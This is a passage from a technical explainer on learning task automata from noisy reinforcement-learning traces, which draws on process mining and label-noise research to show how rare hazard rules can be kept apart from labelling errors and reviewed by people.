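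The generated examples preserve a machine's mistakes as well as its rules. In the earlier example, one wrong verdict led to a spurious state from which entering the office with coffee was a failure. That machine would generate the trace "office, coffee, office: failure". As published, the PROB-IRM algorithm adds such examples after every episode, each with a quarter of the weight of a sampled trace. After 40 episodes, the generated copies of this trace would weigh as much as the ten samples from the episode with the wrong verdict.

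### Traces the learner must explain

Parać and colleagues describe an example's ILASP penalty as its level of certainty. PROB-IRM gives every trace a finite penalty, but ILASP can mix finite and infinite ones. A person could watch the recording of an accident, confirm the events and the verdict, and give that trace an infinite penalty. ILASP would then have to explain that trace, however small the budget for the others. In the earlier example where the agent could succeed at either A or B, one verified trace for each would leave only machines that reward both, so the learner would stop switching between two wrong machines.

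The person has to replace the sampled versions of the trace with the verified sequence. Some of the ten sampled versions of an accident might lack the hazard and record failure after coffee alone, which would contradict every trace in which the agent has picked up the coffee and is still working on the task. If such a version and one of those traces both had infinite penalties, no machine would fit.

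Verification also has to be very accurate. If a reviewer makes a mistake on 1% of traces, a set of 20 verified traces has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a set of 100 has a 63% chance. Each error does as much damage as it would at zero tolerance, so a few carefully checked accidents are safer than a large verified set.

Learners with a κ could use trace weights for the same purpose. If a verified trace weighs more than κ, the formula can't misclassify it. But the weights must add up to 1, so this leaves less weight for the other traces. With κ at 5%, protecting ten traces takes just over half of the total weight, and the learner can then misclassify about 10% of the remaining traces instead of 5%. It would be better for the search to treat the verified traces as fixed conditions and apply κ only to the others. In the K method, this means excluding the verified strings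 from the labels that the solver may contradict.

Even if every trace is binding, the learner may leave out an event that matters. Parac and colleagues describe a Coffee task in which the agent can't reach the office until it has been to the coffee machine. A machine that only checks for the office explains every possible trace, so the learner omits the coffee. The learner could also omit a hazard rule if hazards always occurred together with another event that already leads to failure.

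### A tolerance for each event

A learner could also set a separate limit on unexplained traces for each event, so that errors elsewhere in the data don't use up the allowance for hazard traces. At a noise rate of 5%, the probability of 3 or more wrong labels among 8 traces is 0.6%. A limit of 2 for "hazard after coffee" would rarely reject the correct automaton, and it would always reject the one without the rule, which leaves all 8 traces unexplained. With eight such limits, each with up to a 1% chance of rejecting the correct automaton, the chance that at least one rejects it is up to 8%. The user also has to name the events in advance.

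None of the automaton learners discussed so far has such a setting, but process mining has a close equivalent. Process mining reconstructs how an organisation works from event logs, the records its computer systems keep of each case. The logs contain errors, and most methods handle them by removing infrequent behaviour. According to *Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs* (2017), the usual justification is that a few occurrences are too little evidence of how an activity relates to the others. The same paper shows that frequent activities can also do harm if they occur at random points in the process, and that frequency filters keep them. A detector that often gives false alarms would cause the same problem in task traces. *Discovering Process Models With Long-Term Dependencies While Providing Guarantees* (2022) adds that it is often hard to decide which behaviour is noise,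 and that filtering out rare activities or sequences loses information.

Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Process Discovery*, developed a method that keeps a rare step if the data recorded with the case predict it. For each pair of activities, the method does the following:

1. It trains a decision tree to predict from the recorded data, such as a patient's priority or the nurse in charge, whether the second activity directly follows the first.
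2. It scores the predictions with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and so gives no credit for always predicting the common case.
3. Among the cases where the tree predicts the step, it counts how often the activities occur in each order. The strength of the relation is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum plus 1.
4. It keeps the relation if both the kappa and the strength are high enough, however rare the step is.

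In one example, 150 patients have an X-ray and a doctor's visit. The X-ray comes directly before the visit for 50 patients and directly after it for 100. The strength of the relation "X-ray, then visit" is (50 − 100)/151, or −0.33, so a standard method does not find this rule. But all 50 patients who had the X-ray first had the same nurse, Alice, and among her patients the strength is 50/51, or 0.98.

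Mannhardt and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated hospital cases with three data-dependent exceptions, which applied to 1.4%, 4.3% and 19.1% of the cases. They added a random event to a growing share of the cases and compared the result with the true process. The new method recovered all three exceptions and handled the noise well until a quarter of the cases contained an added event. A standard method with a frequency filter failed to find the true process even without noise. Without the filter, it quickly picked up false relations as the noise increased. The filtered version improved at 20% noise, but only because the random events happened to make one of the real exceptions more frequent.

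This is good evidence that a test on the relevant cases can keep exceptions that a global threshold removes. The method would need some changes for task automata. It uses data recorded with each case, but a trace usually contains only events and a verdict. A log could also store the agent's position. The method considers only activities that directly follow each other, but other events can come between the coffee and the hazard. The experiment added only random errors, so it didn't test the method on errors with a pattern.

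The number of examples also matters. The rarest exception in the simulation had about 1,400 cases. A step that occurs 8 times by accident and never in reverse has a strength of 8/9, or 0.89, just below the threshold of 0.9 used in the experiments. A ninth occurrence would bring it to the threshold.

*Process Mining to Discover and Preserve Infrequent Relations in Event Logs* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to more than 53,000 sequences of laboratory tests from an intensive care database. It illustrates the problem with an emergency patient who goes home straight after a test because the result is normal. A single threshold would remove this step as noise, even though the test result fully explains it.

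### Telling rare examples from wrong ones

Research on classifiers has faced the same problem. People often clean training data by training a classifier and removing the examples it gets wrong. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) lists three ways in which such a filter can remove correct examples. An exception to a general rule can look like an error. The classifier may be unable to represent the true pattern, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve and treats the points off the line as outliers. The classifier has also learned from the wrong labels. All three apply to an automaton that is too small or has learned from noisy traces.

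*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) defines mislabelled examples as ordinary inputs with the wrong label, and separates them from outliers and atypical examples. An accident in Coffee has unusual events but the right label. Accidents and mislabelled examples both disagree with an automaton that lacks the hazard rule, so counting disagreements can't tell them apart.

Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, tested whether various measures can distinguish mislabelled images from difficult ones. They gave different groups of images five levels of label noise and five levels of difficulty. They made a class harder by including fewer images of it, making its images more varied, or moving the images closer to the boundary with another class. Common signs of a wrong label, such as a large prediction error or low confidence, also appear on difficult images,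 so filters based on these signs tend to remove both. Only one of the measures they tested rose with label noise but not with difficulty. It is the distance between the network's internal representation of an image and the average representation of its assigned class, measured when the network reaches 50% accuracy in training. Correctly labelled images move closer to others of their class even when difficult, but mislabelled images often don't.

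An automaton has no internal representation of this kind, so the measure doesn't transfer. The principle behind it still applies, because the 8 accidents share the hazard, while 25 successes mislabeled "failure" share only the wrong label. The single-event test checks for this kind of similarity. Rare images in these experiments are still whole classes, so the results provide little evidence about a group of 8.

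When a group is very small, collecting more evidence is better than refining the filter. According to *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021), removing suspicious labels can fail on rare examples because most of their few labels may be wrong. The paper suggests collecting several labels for each rare example instead of dropping it. Suppose four supervisors independently judge the same accident, and each is wrong 5% of the time. The probability that all four are wrong is 0.05⁴, the same as for four separate accidents with one label each. A single accident that all four label a failure can then pass the test for 1,000 patterns, provided that the supervisors don't tend to make the same mistakes and someone has confirmed the events.

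The alternative is to collect more accidents. If an event occurs in 0.8% of traces, a user needs about 970 traces for a 95% chance of seeing it at least 4 times. If the agent has learned to avoid the hazard and hits it in only 1 of every 1,000 traces, the user needs about 7,750. A user with a simulator can collect accidents much faster by starting episodes with the agent already holding the coffee and standing close to a hazard. Seven more accidents would also bring the total to 15, more than the 14 spare disagreements that K = 64 leaves on average.

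Deliberately causing accidents to collect traces is safe only in a simulator or where the damage would be minor, and it works only for hazards that someone has thought of. It also changes how often the event appears in the data, so the user should leave the extra traces out of any estimate of the noise rate or the detector's base rates.

### What a person should review

A person can also review every trace that the learner leaves unexplained. The automaton without the hazard rule leaves 58 of the 1,000 traces unexplained, and 8 of those are genuine accidents. Reviewing 58 traces is feasible, but at the same rates a set of 100,000 would leave 5,800. The reviewer would also see the traces one at a time, which makes it hard to notice that 8 of the 58 contain the same event.

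Reviewing the rules that disappear as the tolerance rises takes less work. The user learns an automaton at each of several tolerances, compares those at adjacent tolerances, and lists every arrow that has disappeared, along with the traces it explained. The table shows this comparison for the four automata from the section on held-out traces, using a learner that minimises the number of arrows.

| Tolerance K | What disappears | Traces it explained |
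|---|---|---|
| 21 to 50 | 60 spurious arrows, in 30 pairs | 1 per pair |
| 58 | The hazard rule after the coffee | 8 |
| 235 | The need to fetch coffee | 177 |

The reviewer has 32 items to check instead of 58 traces, and sorting them by the number of traces each explains puts the two real rules at the top. Among the arrows that explain only one trace, those involving a safety event deserve a closer look, and the rest can be checked later.

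This list can only include rules that the learner finds at some tolerance, so it will never include a hazard that the detector always misses. At very low tolerances, the solver may also run out of time before it returns anything. WoMine-i, the algorithm in *Discovering Infrequent Behavioral Patterns*, can partly help by searching a process model for structures that rarely occur in the logs. The model must still contain those structures, so a user would have to apply WoMine-i to an automaton learned at a low tolerance.

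Mannhardt and colleagues had an employee check the rare rules from one of their two real logs, which covered 100,000 hospital billing cases. Their method found six relations in this log that the frequency filter had missed, each occurring 212 to 3,619 times. The employee, who worked in the billing process, could explain several of them. For example, some cases skipped the usual billing code because they involved intensive care.

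The other log covered about 150,000 traffic fines in Italy. The rarest relation occurred 83 times, in cases that ended directly after the driver received the result of an appeal. Most of the rule made sense because it covered fines the authorities had dismissed. But it also covered undismissed fines with high postal costs, which drivers still had to pay. The relation passed the method's tests in both situations. Knowledge of the legal process was needed to tell that the first was a legitimate exception and the second was a mistake in how the police handled the cases.
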